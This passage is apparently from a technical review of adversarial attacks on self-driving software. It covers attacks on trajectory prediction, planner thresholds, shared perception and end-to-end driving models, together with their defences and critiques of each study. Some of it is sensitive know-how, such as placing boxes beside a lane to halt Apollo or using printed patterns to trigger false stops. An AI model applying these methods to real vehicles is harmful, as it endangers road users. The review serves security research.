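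The 49 m/s² in the third row does not fairly measure the original attack by Zhang and colleagues. The simulator data included collisions with extreme accelerations, so the limits taken from it were very loose. The positions were also a tenth of a second apart. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of dataset limits this comparison.

The researchers also propose an attack designed to cause a collision that the predictor doesn't forecast. In about 72% of cases, the attacker's new path led to a collision, but only about 2% of the forecasts showed one. They made each forecast at the last moment when the self-driving car could still stop before the junction.

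However, this attack changed the attacker's past path by no more than 5 to 7 cm on average, and the forecasts were about as close to the original future path as in normal driving. The attacker's car therefore drove almost normally until the forecast, then changed course. No predictor can rule out a later change of course from the past path alone, so the 72% may reflect how quickly a driver can cause a crash more than a flaw in Trajectron++. A test with an unchanged past path and the same late turn would help separate the two explanations.

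### Attacks that need only a yes or no

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the information the attacker needs. For each trial path, the attacker needs to know only whether the forecast deviated far enough in the desired direction. The threshold is an average of 2 m sideways or 3 m along the road.

The search starts from a random path that achieves the chosen deviation. It then alternates between small steps that explore other paths at about the same distance from the original and small steps that move closer to the original. It rejects any step to a path that doesn't achieve the deviation. The result is a path close to the original that only just achieves it. The search applies no physical limits, but the researchers count an attack as successful only if the final path satisfies a vehicle model.

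With up to 1,000 trials per scene, the attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against GRIP++ and Trajectron++ without a map, and in 41% against Trajectron++ with a map. When the attack aimed for a larger error in any direction, the average displacement error rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value.

A driver in traffic couldn't get the feedback this attack needs, although Li and colleagues present it as an attack for realistic conditions. The feedback comes from comparing the forecast path with the path the vehicle was later recorded taking, and a self-driving car shows neither to other drivers. At best, an attacker could watch whether the car brakes, and would have to repeat the encounter up to 1,000 times. An attacker with a copy of the predictor could run the search offline, but could then use particle swarm optimisation instead.

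A transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the path on a different predictor, is more practical. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 90% of transferred paths increased the error at least slightly. They caused 61% to 65% as much error on FQA as on the predictor they were designed for, but only about 16% as much on Trajectron++.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to current predictors, because even the 2026 tests used GRIP++ (2019) and Trajectron++ (2020). In the dataset tests, researchers changed the recorded positions directly, but in a car, the tracker's Kalman filter would smooth out part of a small swerve before it reached the predictor.

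### Smoothing the path and retraining the predictor

Attack paths tend to change acceleration often, so Zhang and colleagues tried replacing each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If a car alternates between 30 cm left and 30 cm right of its normal path, the smoothed path alternates between 10 cm left and 10 cm right. But smoothing also blurs real manoeuvres. When they smoothed every path while the predictor was in use, but not during training, the prediction error fell by 13% under attack and rose by 28% without an attack.

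Smoothing only suspicious paths reduced this drawback. A detector based on how much the acceleration varied caught 88% of attack paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. Smoothing only the flagged paths lowered the error on attacked paths by 12% and raised the error on normal ones by 6%. But the detector would be useless as an alarm, because if one path in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 300 false alarms for every real one.

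Changing the training data as well worked better. The researchers added random shifts to half the training paths and smoothed the data during both training and use. This cut the error under attack by 26% according to their results section (28% according to the introduction) and raised the error without an attack by 11%. In the lane-change case, the required deceleration fell from 12 to 6 m/s², which is still an emergency stop. The attack that hid a real lane change succeeded with these defences already in place, because the path was smooth.

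Adversarial training replaces the random shifts with the most harmful ones. At every training step, the computer finds the shift δ that most increases the predictor's error, then adjusts the predictor's parameters θ to reduce it:

minimise over θ: the maximum over δ of error(X + δ, Y)

where X is the history and Y the actual future. Hagenus and colleagues note that training on altered data often makes a model worse on normal data, which matters in a car because nearly all traffic is normal.

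*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version called RobustTraj to reduce this drawback. Many predictors draw random numbers to produce several possible futures, which makes it hard to find the worst shift. While searching for that shift, RobustTraj replaces the random draws with the most likely value. It also trains on normal paths alongside altered ones, penalises large differences between the predictor's internal features for normal and altered histories, and adds simulated paths that a car could drive.

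The table shows the ADE for AgentFormer on nuScenes, counting only the best of five forecasts. Where two values appear under normal data, they are for the versions trained for attacks of up to 0.5 m and up to 1 m.

| Training | Normal data | Attack up to 0.5 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | 8.57 m |
| Random shifts and smoothing | 2.17 / 2.13 m | 4.14 m | 6.62 m |
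| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 / 2.56 m | 3.81 m | 6.81 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 / 1.95 m | 2.73 m | 2.86 m |

RobustTraj cut the forecast error under attack by 46% when the attack could shift positions by up to 0.5 m, and by 67% when it could shift them by up to 1 m. The error without an attack rose by 3% and 5% respectively, compared with more than 35% for plain adversarial training. These attacks limited how far each position could move, but not how the car would have to accelerate or steer. They raised AgentFormer's error to 8.57 m, while AdvDO, which used paths a car could drive, raised it to 3.39 m. The benefit against realistic attacks could therefore be smaller.

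### From a wrong forecast to a wrong plan

Of the four attacks and the RobustTraj defence, only AdvDO and RobustTraj report collision counts from a planner that reacts to new forecasts. Zhang and colleagues describe individual cases, and neither Schumann and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran such a planner.

Cao and colleagues tested AdvDO with two planners. One follows fixed rules and stays in the middle of its lane. The other uses model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the vehicle to repeatedly compute the best sequence of control commands. In the open-loop test, each planner made one 6-second plan and followed it to the end. In the closed-loop test, it made a new plan every half second, and the attacker tried to mislead six forecasts in a row. The table gives the number of scenes, out of 150, that ended badly.

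| Planner and outcome | One 6-second plan | New plan every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based: collision | 26 (17%) | 12 (8%) |
| MPC: collision | 10 (7%) | 7 (5%) |
| MPC: left the road | 43 (29%) | 23 (15%) |

Replanning roughly halved two of the three rates. The drop in MPC collisions, from ten to seven, could be chance. Some of the improvement may also come from the attack being harder, since one continuous path had to mislead six forecasts instead of one. When Zhang and colleagues extended their attack on Apolloscape from a single forecast to 3 seconds, the share of deviations above 1.85 m fell from 54% to 22%.

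Even the closed-loop rates are hard to attribute to the attack, because the results don't include the same drives without the attack. The other cars also replayed their recorded movements, so a car behind couldn't brake when the self-driving car stopped unexpectedly. One of the illustrated crashes is such a rear-end collision, which a real driver might have avoided.

Cao and colleagues later tested RobustTraj with an MPC planner in closed loop. The attack caused ten collisions with the standard version of AgentFormer and none with the RobustTraj version. This is the best evidence that a more robust predictor can prevent crashes, but Cao and colleagues give neither the number of scenes nor results for other planners.

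Frequent replanning reduces the effect of false alarms. Suppose a self-driving car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) brakes at 6 m/s² because of one wrong forecast, and the next forecast, half a second later, is correct. The car has slowed by 3 m/s. If it then accelerates at 2 m/s², it is back at 30 mph 1.5 seconds later and 3 m behind where it would have been. A driver following one second behind has a gap of 13.4 m, so they would probably notice the braking but not crash.

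If the attacker keeps the false forecast going for 3 seconds, the self-driving car stops completely after 2.2 seconds. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard would hit it at about 9 m/s (20 mph).

Replanning helps less when the attack hides a real danger, because the car can't recover the braking distance it has lost. Suppose a car at 30 mph needs 15 m to stop and an obstacle is 15 m ahead. If the car recognises the danger only at the next plan, half a second later, it has already travelled 6.7 m. It then has 8.3 m left to brake and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. One wrong forecast at the last moment for braking can therefore cause a crash, while a false alarm has to persist over several plans to do similar harm.

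## Which perception errors change the planner's decision?

A perception error changes the plan if it shifts an object's perceived position enough to cross one of the planner's thresholds, such as the minimum free width of a lane. Near a threshold, an error of a few centimetres can change the plan, while an error of several metres elsewhere may have no effect. Some planners are so cautious that they stop for objects beside the road even without a perception error.

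### How a planner compares paths

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes three layers of planning in industry-grade systems. Route planning picks the roads, behavioural planning decides whether to cruise, stop or change lanes, and local planning turns that decision into an exact path.

A common way to choose a path is to generate many candidates and reject any that comes too close to an object's current or forecast position. The planner then gives each remaining candidate a cost, for example

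cost = w₁ · (closeness to objects) + w₂ · (distance from lane centre) + w₃ · (harsh braking or steering) + w₄ · (lost time)

where engineers choose the weights w. The candidate with the lowest cost wins, and if none survives, the car stops.

The planner chooses the maneuver with the lowest cost. A small error in an object's estimated position changes these costs only slightly, but that can change the decision when two maneuvers have nearly equal costs. Suppose that driving past a stopped car has a cost of 10 and stopping behind it has a cost of 10.4. A position error that adds 0.5 to the cost of passing makes the car stop. If the cost of passing were 4, the same error would not change the decision.

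### A stopped car and half a metre

Apollo's lane-following code has a fixed limit of this kind. It leaves a buffer of 0.4 m beside each stationary object and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining width is less than 2.11 m, the default width of the self-driving car. If a stopped car projects i metres into a lane W metres wide, then

free width = W − i − 0.4 m

A car just outside the lane has a negative i. Suppose the near side of a stopped car is 25 cm outside the line, and a half-metre error makes it appear 25 cm inside.

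| Lane width | Free width, correct position | Free width, shifted position |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 m | 2.55 m: drive past | 2.05 m: stop |
| 3.5 m | 3.35 m: drive past | 2.85 m: drive past |

The narrow lane has the minimum urban width that Wan and colleagues cite, and the self-driving car stops there because the free width is 6 cm too small. In the wider lane, the stopped car would have to appear to project 99 cm into the lane before the decision changed. If the stopped car were 3 m outside the lane line, even a 2 m error in its perceived position would not change the free width.

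The opposite error is more dangerous. If the stopped car extends 25 cm into the narrow lane but appears to be 25 cm outside it, the planner drives on when it should stop. If the self-driving car kept to the middle of the lane, it would pass with 4.5 cm to spare, because the buffer absorbs most of the error. But the planner's limits would also allow a path that overlaps the stopped car by 10 cm.

### Crashes with nearly perfect detection scores

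Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the most harmless-looking errors that still cause a crash. They looked for the altered detections ŷ that

maximise m(ŷ, y), subject to r < 0

Here y is the true scene, m is a detection score that equals 1 for perfect perception, and r is a driving safety score that is negative when the car breaks a rule, for example by colliding.

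The search starts by hiding one vehicle at a time for the whole drive. If this causes a crash, the search repeatedly shortens the time the vehicle is hidden to find the shortest period that still causes a crash. It then restores some of the missing detections with small random errors in position and heading. It keeps a change only if the score rises and the car still crashes.

The researchers ran this search on two planners in five CARLA scenarios. One planner follows its lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead, and the other computes an optimised path. A Kalman-filter tracker confirmed each object after one detection and deleted it after one second without another. The table shows the results when the search also penalised long runs of misses. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines average precision with errors in position, heading and other properties.

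| Scenario | Missed detections | Successful detections | Mean position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 63 | 410 | 0.55 m | 0.78 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 35 | 674 | 0.05 m | 0.96 |
| Overtaking | 2 | 339 | 0.21 m | 0.94 |
| Right turn | 6 | 807 | 0.14 m | 0.96 |
| Left turn | 1 | 383 | 0.12 m | 0.95 |

Every case in the table ended in a crash, yet most of the scores are above the 99th percentile of what BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar, achieves on real driving data. This is largely because the errors cluster in the moments when the self-driving car is close to the vehicle it will hit, while detections of uninvolved vehicles stay almost perfect and keep the average high. Some of the errors also shift a vehicle's box in successive steps, which misleads the tracker much as hijacking does.

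Such errors are unlikely to arise by accident. Sadeghi and colleagues had first tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical BEVFusion errors caused no crash in any scenario, though the true crash rate could still be up to about 3% per scenario. When they added further random errors to the harmful sequences, the crashes quickly disappeared, so an attacker would need precise control. They edited the detector's output directly and did not test whether a patch could produce the same errors. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not react, although the researchers saw little difference when they ran the full simulator.

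### Scoring detections by their effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, propose judging a detector by how much its errors change a plan. They trained a neural planner that divides the surroundings into squares of 30 cm and gives each one a probability of containing the self-driving car at several moments over the next few seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the difference between the two forecasts over all those moments:

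PKL = Σ over time Σ over squares P · log(P / Q)

P is the probability given the true objects and Q the probability given the detected ones. If the plans agree, PKL is zero.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the planner can only drive on or stop. Given the true objects, it assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. A false car in a distant car park might change this to 88% and 12%, for a PKL of 0.002. A false car directly ahead might reverse the probabilities to 10% and 90%, for a much higher PKL of 1.76. A metric that only counts false objects would give both errors the same score.

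Philion and colleagues found this pattern on the nuScenes driving dataset. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS stayed about the same whichever vehicles they chose, but PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. One leading detector's worst mistake, as measured by PKL, was a false object just in front of the car, which made a truck ahead seem to be reversing. In the scene where it scored best, the detector reported several pedestrians who weren't there, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and had no reason to move.

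The researchers also asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes where the two metrics disagreed. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This is evidence that PKL matches people's intuition about danger, but it doesn't show that PKL predicts crashes. Some comments also suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

PKL also depends on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores from such metrics are comparable only if they come from the same planner. PKL measures how much the plan changes, not whether the new plan is dangerous. In the two-outcome example, an error that turns a 90% chance of stopping into a 90% chance of driving on scores 1.76, the same as the false stop.

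Newer metrics judge perception errors by their effect on safety. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) treats a box placed too far away as unsafe, because the car may hit the real object, and a box placed too near as safe, because the car tends to stop early. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how hard a maneuver the car would need to avoid a collision after each error. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses simple geometric rules that need no planner, and reports checking them against collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

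### Stopping for boxes beside the road

Wan and colleagues studied planners that change their decision without any perception error. Their tool, PlanFuzz, automatically searches for harmless objects that make a planner stop or abandon a manoeuvre. It gives the planner the objects' true positions, so any mistake comes from the planner.

When the car is following a lane, PlanFuzz counts a stop as unnecessary if every stationary object is off the road and no pedestrian or other vehicle is about to enter the car's lane. It places objects at random, then moves any that violate these conditions to the nearest permitted position. For example, it moves a cardboard box in the lane to just outside the line.

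A planner's output is usually only "drive" or "stop", which gives a search little guidance. PlanFuzz therefore reads the numbers inside the planner's code. If the free width is 2.3 m and the limit is 2.11 m, the placement is 19 cm from causing a stop. The tool keeps the placements that come closest, varies and recombines them, and repeats.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware, starting from 40 simulated drives in eight kinds of scenario. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, and seven of those could stop it permanently. The search took 46 seconds per flaw on average, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours. Wan and colleagues attribute eight flaws to overcautious settings or rules and one to a probable programming error.

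One flaw is the lane-width rule from the worked example. If two boxes sit just outside the lines of a 2.7 m lane, Apollo subtracts a 0.4 m buffer for each. That leaves 2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 m, so Apollo treats the empty lane as blocked. Autoware's buffer is 1.2 m, so the same attack works on single-lane roads up to 4.35 m wide. In simulation, the Autoware car stopped about 10 m before the boxes and was still there half an hour later.

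At a four-way stop, Apollo waits for every vehicle and bicycle that arrived earlier. This includes bicycles parked up to 5 m from the centre of a lane, and two of them kept the car at the line indefinitely. Another flaw can prevent lane changes. Apollo treats the neighbouring lane as occupied if a nearby vehicle's side comes within 2.5 m of that lane's centre. In lanes 3.55 m wide, a 2.11 m wide car following close behind Apollo in the middle of the same lane is already that close, so Apollo doesn't change lanes.

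The simulations used the complete Apollo or Autoware software. For a physical test, the researchers put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a 3.5 m lane in a car park and manually drove a car with lidar past them. When they ran Autoware on the recordings, it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. The tests covered Apollo 3.0 and 5.0, and the researchers confirmed that the flaws in 5.0 remained in 6.0, the latest version at the time. They did not test commercial self-driving taxis.

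These flaws also make perception attacks easier. With one real box at the edge of a 2.7 m lane, Apollo has 2.3 m of free width, so an attacker only has to shift the box's estimated position by another 20 cm.

### False data from another car

In collaborative perception, vehicles send each other sensor data so that each can see past obstructions. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies systems in which vehicles exchange the numerical features that their neural networks compute from lidar. The attacker controls one of the vehicles and has white-box access to the perception model, but does not know the victim's tracker, predictor or planner.

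The attacker shifts the estimated position of a real vehicle by at most half a metre per frame. To do this, a computer simulates the lidar points the vehicle would produce at the false position and converts them into features. In most tests, it also multiplies the features by two or three so that they outweigh the data from other vehicles. A small neural network then corrects the result. The process takes 36 milliseconds, fast enough to run in traffic.

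In tests on recorded scenes, half-metre shifts over three frames typically led to a tracking error of about 1.4 m and a forecast error of 3 to 5 m. A scene counted as dangerous if the forecast brought the other vehicle within 3 m of the victim. When the attacker had access to the victim's predictor, the attack produced such a forecast in 25% to 46% of simulated scenes, but only 11% of scenes from real roads.

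Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack in closed loop in CARLA, with adaptive cruise control as the planner. Move-in attacks, which like tracker hijacking make a vehicle appear to cut in, caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 cases and slowed the car by an average of 11.7 km/h within a second. That deceleration, about 3.3 m/s², is closer to firm braking than to an emergency stop.

In the move-out tests, the attacker made a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. In 4 of 10 cases the car braked late, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. A car can still avoid a crash at that point. At 22 km/h, braking at 6 m/s², it can stop if it starts braking with at least half a second left. But in the worst case only 0.1 seconds remained. The researchers show two collisions, at 12 and 13 km/h, but give no overall collision rate.

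Some attacks failed because the perception error did not cross the planner's thresholds. In one run, the false vehicle appeared to enter the lane too far ahead for the cruise control to react, so the car kept its speed. The attack also alternated between altered and unaltered frames, and in another run an unaltered frame showed the obstacle in the lane again in time for the car to stop safely. The results are not fully repeatable, because on roads where a search had found a successful attack, the car did not always brake in a second run.

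### Checking the objects that matter

Existing defences mostly missed these attacks because they look for large disagreements or average over the whole scene. Zhang and colleagues propose PoseGuard, which concentrates on objects near a decision boundary. To find them, it can shift each object's box by half a metre and check whether the car's decision might change. If it might, PoseGuard compares the shared detection of that object with the detection from the car's own sensors. If the two disagree, it compares the vehicles' features for the area around the object and raises an alarm if the differences are unusually large.

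At a 5% false-positive rate, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of attacks in the simulated scenes and about half in the real-road data. The older defences detected at most 13%. PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs.

But PoseGuard detects far fewer attacks when the attacker doesn't amplify the features. Against V2VNet, one of the perception models, the full attack moved the box as intended in 94% of single-frame tests, and PoseGuard's feature check caught 99% of attacks. Without amplification or the correcting network, the attack succeeded in 68% of tests, and the check caught only 15% of attacks. An attacker who knew about the defence could accept the lower success rate to make detection less likely. The researchers also don't settle what the car should do after an alarm, since discarding the shared data could hide vehicles that its own sensors can't detect.

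### False stops and missed stops

As with wrong forecasts, a single missed stop usually does more harm than a single false one. The harm from a false stop depends on the traffic behind. In the average move-in result, the car loses 11.7 km/h in one second. If the following driver reacts 1.5 seconds later and brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 4.9 m. A driver following one second behind at 22 km/h has a gap of 6.1 m and just avoids a collision. A full emergency stop at a higher speed could cause a collision, and Wan and colleagues name motorway exit ramps as especially dangerous.

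False stops can also last much longer. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo taxi that got stuck at traffic cones for more than ten minutes, although its display showed the surroundings correctly. Remote help made the problem worse, and a road crew had to come. An attacker who caused such a stop outside a fire station could do serious harm without a collision.

A smaller safety buffer would prevent some false stops but give less protection against collisions. If Apollo's buffer were 0.2 m instead of 0.4 m, the half-metre error in the narrow lane would no longer cause a false stop. But with the opposite error, the planner could choose a path that overlaps the stopped car by 25 cm instead of 10 cm. Wan and colleagues suggest a buffer that shrinks at low speed, so that a car could creep past roadside boxes but keep a wider margin when driving faster. They left its design and testing to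 future work.

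## Does a patch that fools an end-to-end driving model also move the car?

A patch that fools an end-to-end driving model can often stop the car. Steering it off course is harder, because some newer models check their direction against GPS. Older models lacked this check, and in simulation two black lines on the road could make them drive off it.

### Painted lines and video billboards

In *DeepBillboard* (2018), researchers designed billboards that shifted a model's steering angle, but tested them only on recorded video. The model's steering couldn't change later frames in this open-loop test, so they included recordings of a car driving abnormally to capture some of the views a misled car would have.

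In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) presented what they called the first end-to-end attacks on autonomous driving in simulation. They painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator and tested the two driving models that came with it. One had learned by imitating human drivers and the other by trial and error. Both sent their steering, acceleration and braking outputs straight to the controls.

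The same group extended the search later that year. Scoring a pattern took a simulated drive of 20 to 40 seconds, so the attacker had no gradient to follow. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, used Bayesian optimisation instead. This method fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries the pattern δ with the highest expected improvement:

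E[max(0, f(δ) − best score so far)]

where f(δ) is the score of the pattern.

Scoring a pattern by the sum of the steering angles works poorly because the imitation-learned model can recover from errors. Suppose a pattern makes the car steer left by 0.3 for ten frames, and the model then steers right by 0.3 for ten frames to get back. The sum is zero, as if the pattern had done nothing. The absolute differences from a normal drive on a straight road add up to 6, so a score based on them reflects the pattern's effect. On a straight road, 1% of the search runs ended in the opposite lane when the researchers used the sum, and 77% when they used the absolute differences.

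The table gives the share of 600 search runs with each outcome, using the absolute differences. One run can have several outcomes.

| Road | Opposite lane | Off the road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right bend | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

These success rates cover many patterns, not a single one. The search repeatedly tries patterns similar to those that have already worked, so a high percentage partly shows that the search was efficient.

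Boloor and colleagues also examined why the lines worked in one right bend. Without the lines, the model steered right by 0.58. With them, it steered left by 0.18, close to the 0.24 it used in an ordinary left bend. They traced the network's strongest internal signals back to the image. In the right bend without the lines, these signals came mainly from the double yellow line in the middle of the road. With the lines added, they came from the painted lines, and in the ordinary left bend they came from the kerb. The researchers suspect that the network treated the lines as a kerb and steered away from them.

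In *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (2019), Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a video billboard to attack an imitation-learned model of the same design. A camera in the billboard estimates the approaching car's position and angle. For each position, the attacker computes the image that makes the network output the desired steering angle, simulates where the car will go next, and repeats this from there. The attacker needs white-box access to the network.

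One fixed image made the car go straight instead of turning right, but moving a car from a straight road into the opposite lane took a sequence of images. The same sequence worked in heavy rain with other traffic, where the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. Patel and colleagues show individual drives and give no success rates. A news article from NYU Tandon, their engineering school, describes the team putting up a billboard beside a highway, but the billboard and highway existed only in the simulator. The journal version, *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (2022), also describes tests in CARLA.

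Both groups found it easier to suppress a turn than to create one. In a further test, Boloor and colleagues tried to send the car along a different route at a junction without causing an infraction. They made a car due to turn right go straight in 26% of runs, and a car due to turn left go straight in 24%. They made a car due to go straight turn right in 15% of runs, but never made it turn left.

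### When other software overrules the model

Wong and colleagues point out that these earlier attacks targeted a model made for an old version of CARLA, and that newer driving systems add controllers and rules. They tested the unchanged published code of three models from the CARLA Leaderboard, TCP, NEAT and Rails, on one straight road and one right turn in Town 2, a CARLA map. When not under attack, all three models drove both routes without an infraction.

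On the straight road, a patch on the road surface stopped all three cars before they completed the route. In the tests with TCP, a patch of random noise did not stop the car, and neither did a patch optimised without allowing for changes in colour and lighting. The full version, which allowed for those changes, stopped the car in all three trials.

The patch might not work as well in real daylight. The simulator's sunlight bleached the patches so much that Wong and colleagues turned off lighting effects on them. The simpler patch failed, which suggests that even moderate colour errors can defeat the attack.

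For the steering attacks, they optimised the patches to minimise

0.1 · (speed error)² + 50 · (direction error)²

where each error is the difference between the model's output and the attacker's target. The aim was to send the car into the opposite lane on the straight road and make it miss the right turn. These attacks used two patches of 6 m² each, compared with one of 4 m² for a stop.

The patches changed the aim angle, the direction of the model's waypoints, but neither TCP nor NEAT left its lane. To find out why, the researchers turned off the rule that steers towards the next GPS target when the waypoints point too far away from it. They also replaced the model's aim angle with a constant one to simulate an attacker with complete control of the model.

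| Source of the wrong aim angle | GPS rule | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | On | Stays in lane | Stays in lane |
| Patches | Off | Leaves lane | Stays in lane |
| Constant angle | On | Stays in lane | Stays in lane |
| Constant angle | Off | Leaves lane | Leaves lane |

For TCP, the GPS rule alone explains the failure. For NEAT, Wong and colleagues think the PID controller, which turns waypoints into steering commands, also contributed. But the controller passed on the constant angle, so it does not block every wrong direction. The patches only weakened the model's right turn, and that error may have been too small or too brief to change the steering command.

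An attacker who knew the GPS rule could try to stay just within its limit. Suppose a simplified rule allows a difference of 10° between the model's direction and the direction of the GPS target, and the attacker turns the car 9° to the left. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane is 75 cm from the line. As the car drifts left, the target lies further to its right, so the difference grows. If the target starts 20 m ahead, the difference reaches 10° after about 30 cm of drift, and the car steers back. If the target starts 50 m ahead, the car drifts 79 cm before steering back, so it just crosses the line.

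The protection therefore depends on the route. Wong and colleagues estimate from the positions of the GPS targets that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2. They tried only two places, so the estimate doesn't show that attacks would work in the rest.

They did not try to steer Rails, which would have been a useful comparison. Rails outputs control commands directly and doesn't use GPS targets, so it is closer to the older models that left the road.

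### Two pedestrians walking beside the car

Patches can also stop a car by imitating a stop sign. *Dynamic Deception* hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on pedestrians' shirts in CARLA. The researchers optimised the pattern on the detector YOLOv5, without access to the driving model.

The driving model was SimLingo (2025), which uses a language model to interpret camera images. The researchers chose it because it was the only one of 27 available models that stopped properly at real stop signs. They suggest that the others learned to ignore stop signs because the Leaderboard gives only a light penalty for running one. A false stop sign would presumably have little effect on those models, but only because they also ignore real ones.

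In early trials, the pattern stopped the car when the researchers put it on a signpost or on an unrealistically enlarged pedestrian. A normal-sized shirt was too small, so they printed half the pattern on each of two shirts and placed one pedestrian slightly behind the other so that the halves lined up in the car's camera. The pedestrians stood still in some runs and walked towards the junction at about the car's speed in others. The table shows the number of runs out of ten in which the car stopped completely while reporting a stop sign.

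| Shirts | One pedestrian, standing or moving | Two standing | Two moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flower without the attack pattern | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with the attack pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |

There is strong evidence that the pedestrians' movement affects whether the car stops. It stopped in 19 of 70 runs with two moving pedestrians and in none of 70 runs with two standing ones. These counts include the tests in which only one of the two pedestrians wore a picture.

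The evidence for the attack pattern is much weaker. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a difference as large as five stops against three would arise by chance about 65% of the time. Even for five stops against one with plain shirts, the chance is 14%. Half the flower caused as many stops with the pattern as without it. On YOLOv5, the pattern raised the success rate from 0.7% to 33%, so most of its advantage may have disappeared on the new model.

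Moving pedestrians affected the car's driving more than stationary ones, even though they caused fewer errors. With the full pattern, SimLingo reported a stop sign an average of 26 times per run when the pedestrians stood still and 22 times when they moved. The researchers suggest that moving pedestrians kept the pattern in view, so the car slowed earlier and was more likely to stop when it reached the junction. The junction probably contributed too, because SimLingo reported a stop sign there six times per run even with no pedestrians present.

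The attack works only if the car is slow enough for pedestrians to keep up, and it makes the car stop rather than crash. *Dynamic Deception* describes an earlier attack that made the driving model Transfuser speed up and hit a pedestrian wearing a patch, but that pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, facing the car.

### Blurred images and false objects

An attacker who can disturb the whole camera image can do much more damage. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three published attacks on Transfuser and InterFuser, two Leaderboard models that combine cameras with lidar. Poltergeist blurs the picture with sound waves, SNAL digitally adds faint false objects, and ESIA adds coloured stripes through electromagnetic interference. The study simulated the effects of all three on the images and left the lidar data unchanged.

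The table gives the driving score, which multiplies route completion by penalties for infractions. For SNAL and ESIA, it shows the strongest version.

| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Poltergeist | Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Poltergeist | Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Poltergeist | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| SNAL | Every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
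| SNAL | Every 4th | 21.6 | 35 |
| SNAL | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| ESIA | Every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| ESIA | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| ESIA | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Two of Transfuser's scores are close to zero for different reasons. With every frame blurred, the car covered 65% of the route, hit something 11 times and ran three red lights. With stripes in every frame, it got stuck after about 3 m, with no infractions recorded.

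The smaller differences are unreliable. Sahu and colleagues used a single 1,130 m route and reported no repeated runs, and one collision with another vehicle can lower a score from 100 to 60. That may be why stripes in every 11th frame appear to harm Transfuser more than stripes in every fourth frame.

InterFuser has a safety controller that can restrict the model's planned actions, and Sahu and colleagues credit it with reducing the attacks' effects. Across all 18 attacked runs per model, some of which used weaker versions of SNAL and ESIA, InterFuser had 13 collisions and Transfuser had 51. But InterFuser ran 12 red lights, while Transfuser ran four. The two models also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test InterFuser without its controller.

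The paper also presents a detector, likewise called AD², that compares overlapping images from three cameras and two successive moments. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of the three attacks, in 0.16 milliseconds each. However, it had been trained on the same three attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it. It might also miss a printed patch, which is physically on the road and so looks consistent from every camera.

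Even with no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that would be about two false alarms a minute.

### Why a false stop is easier to cause

Stopping attacks worked better than steering attacks, but the time each needs to take effect doesn't explain the difference. A car traveling at 6 m/s stops in one second if it brakes at 6 m/s². At the same speed, a car that heads 9° to the left from the middle of its lane crosses the line in the example above after 0.8 seconds if nothing corrects it.

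A more likely reason is that the software has less information to detect a false stop. A rule can check the model's direction against the GPS route, but the route doesn't show whether the road is clear. Cars often have good reason to stop, so a rule that overrode unexpected braking could make the car hit a real obstacle.

Closed-loop feedback also helps an attack that causes a false stop, because a slowing car keeps the patch in view. If the car stops where the patch still works, it may stay there. To steer a car whose model has learned to recover, the attacker has to keep misleading the model as the car's position changes, as Patel and colleagues did with their video.

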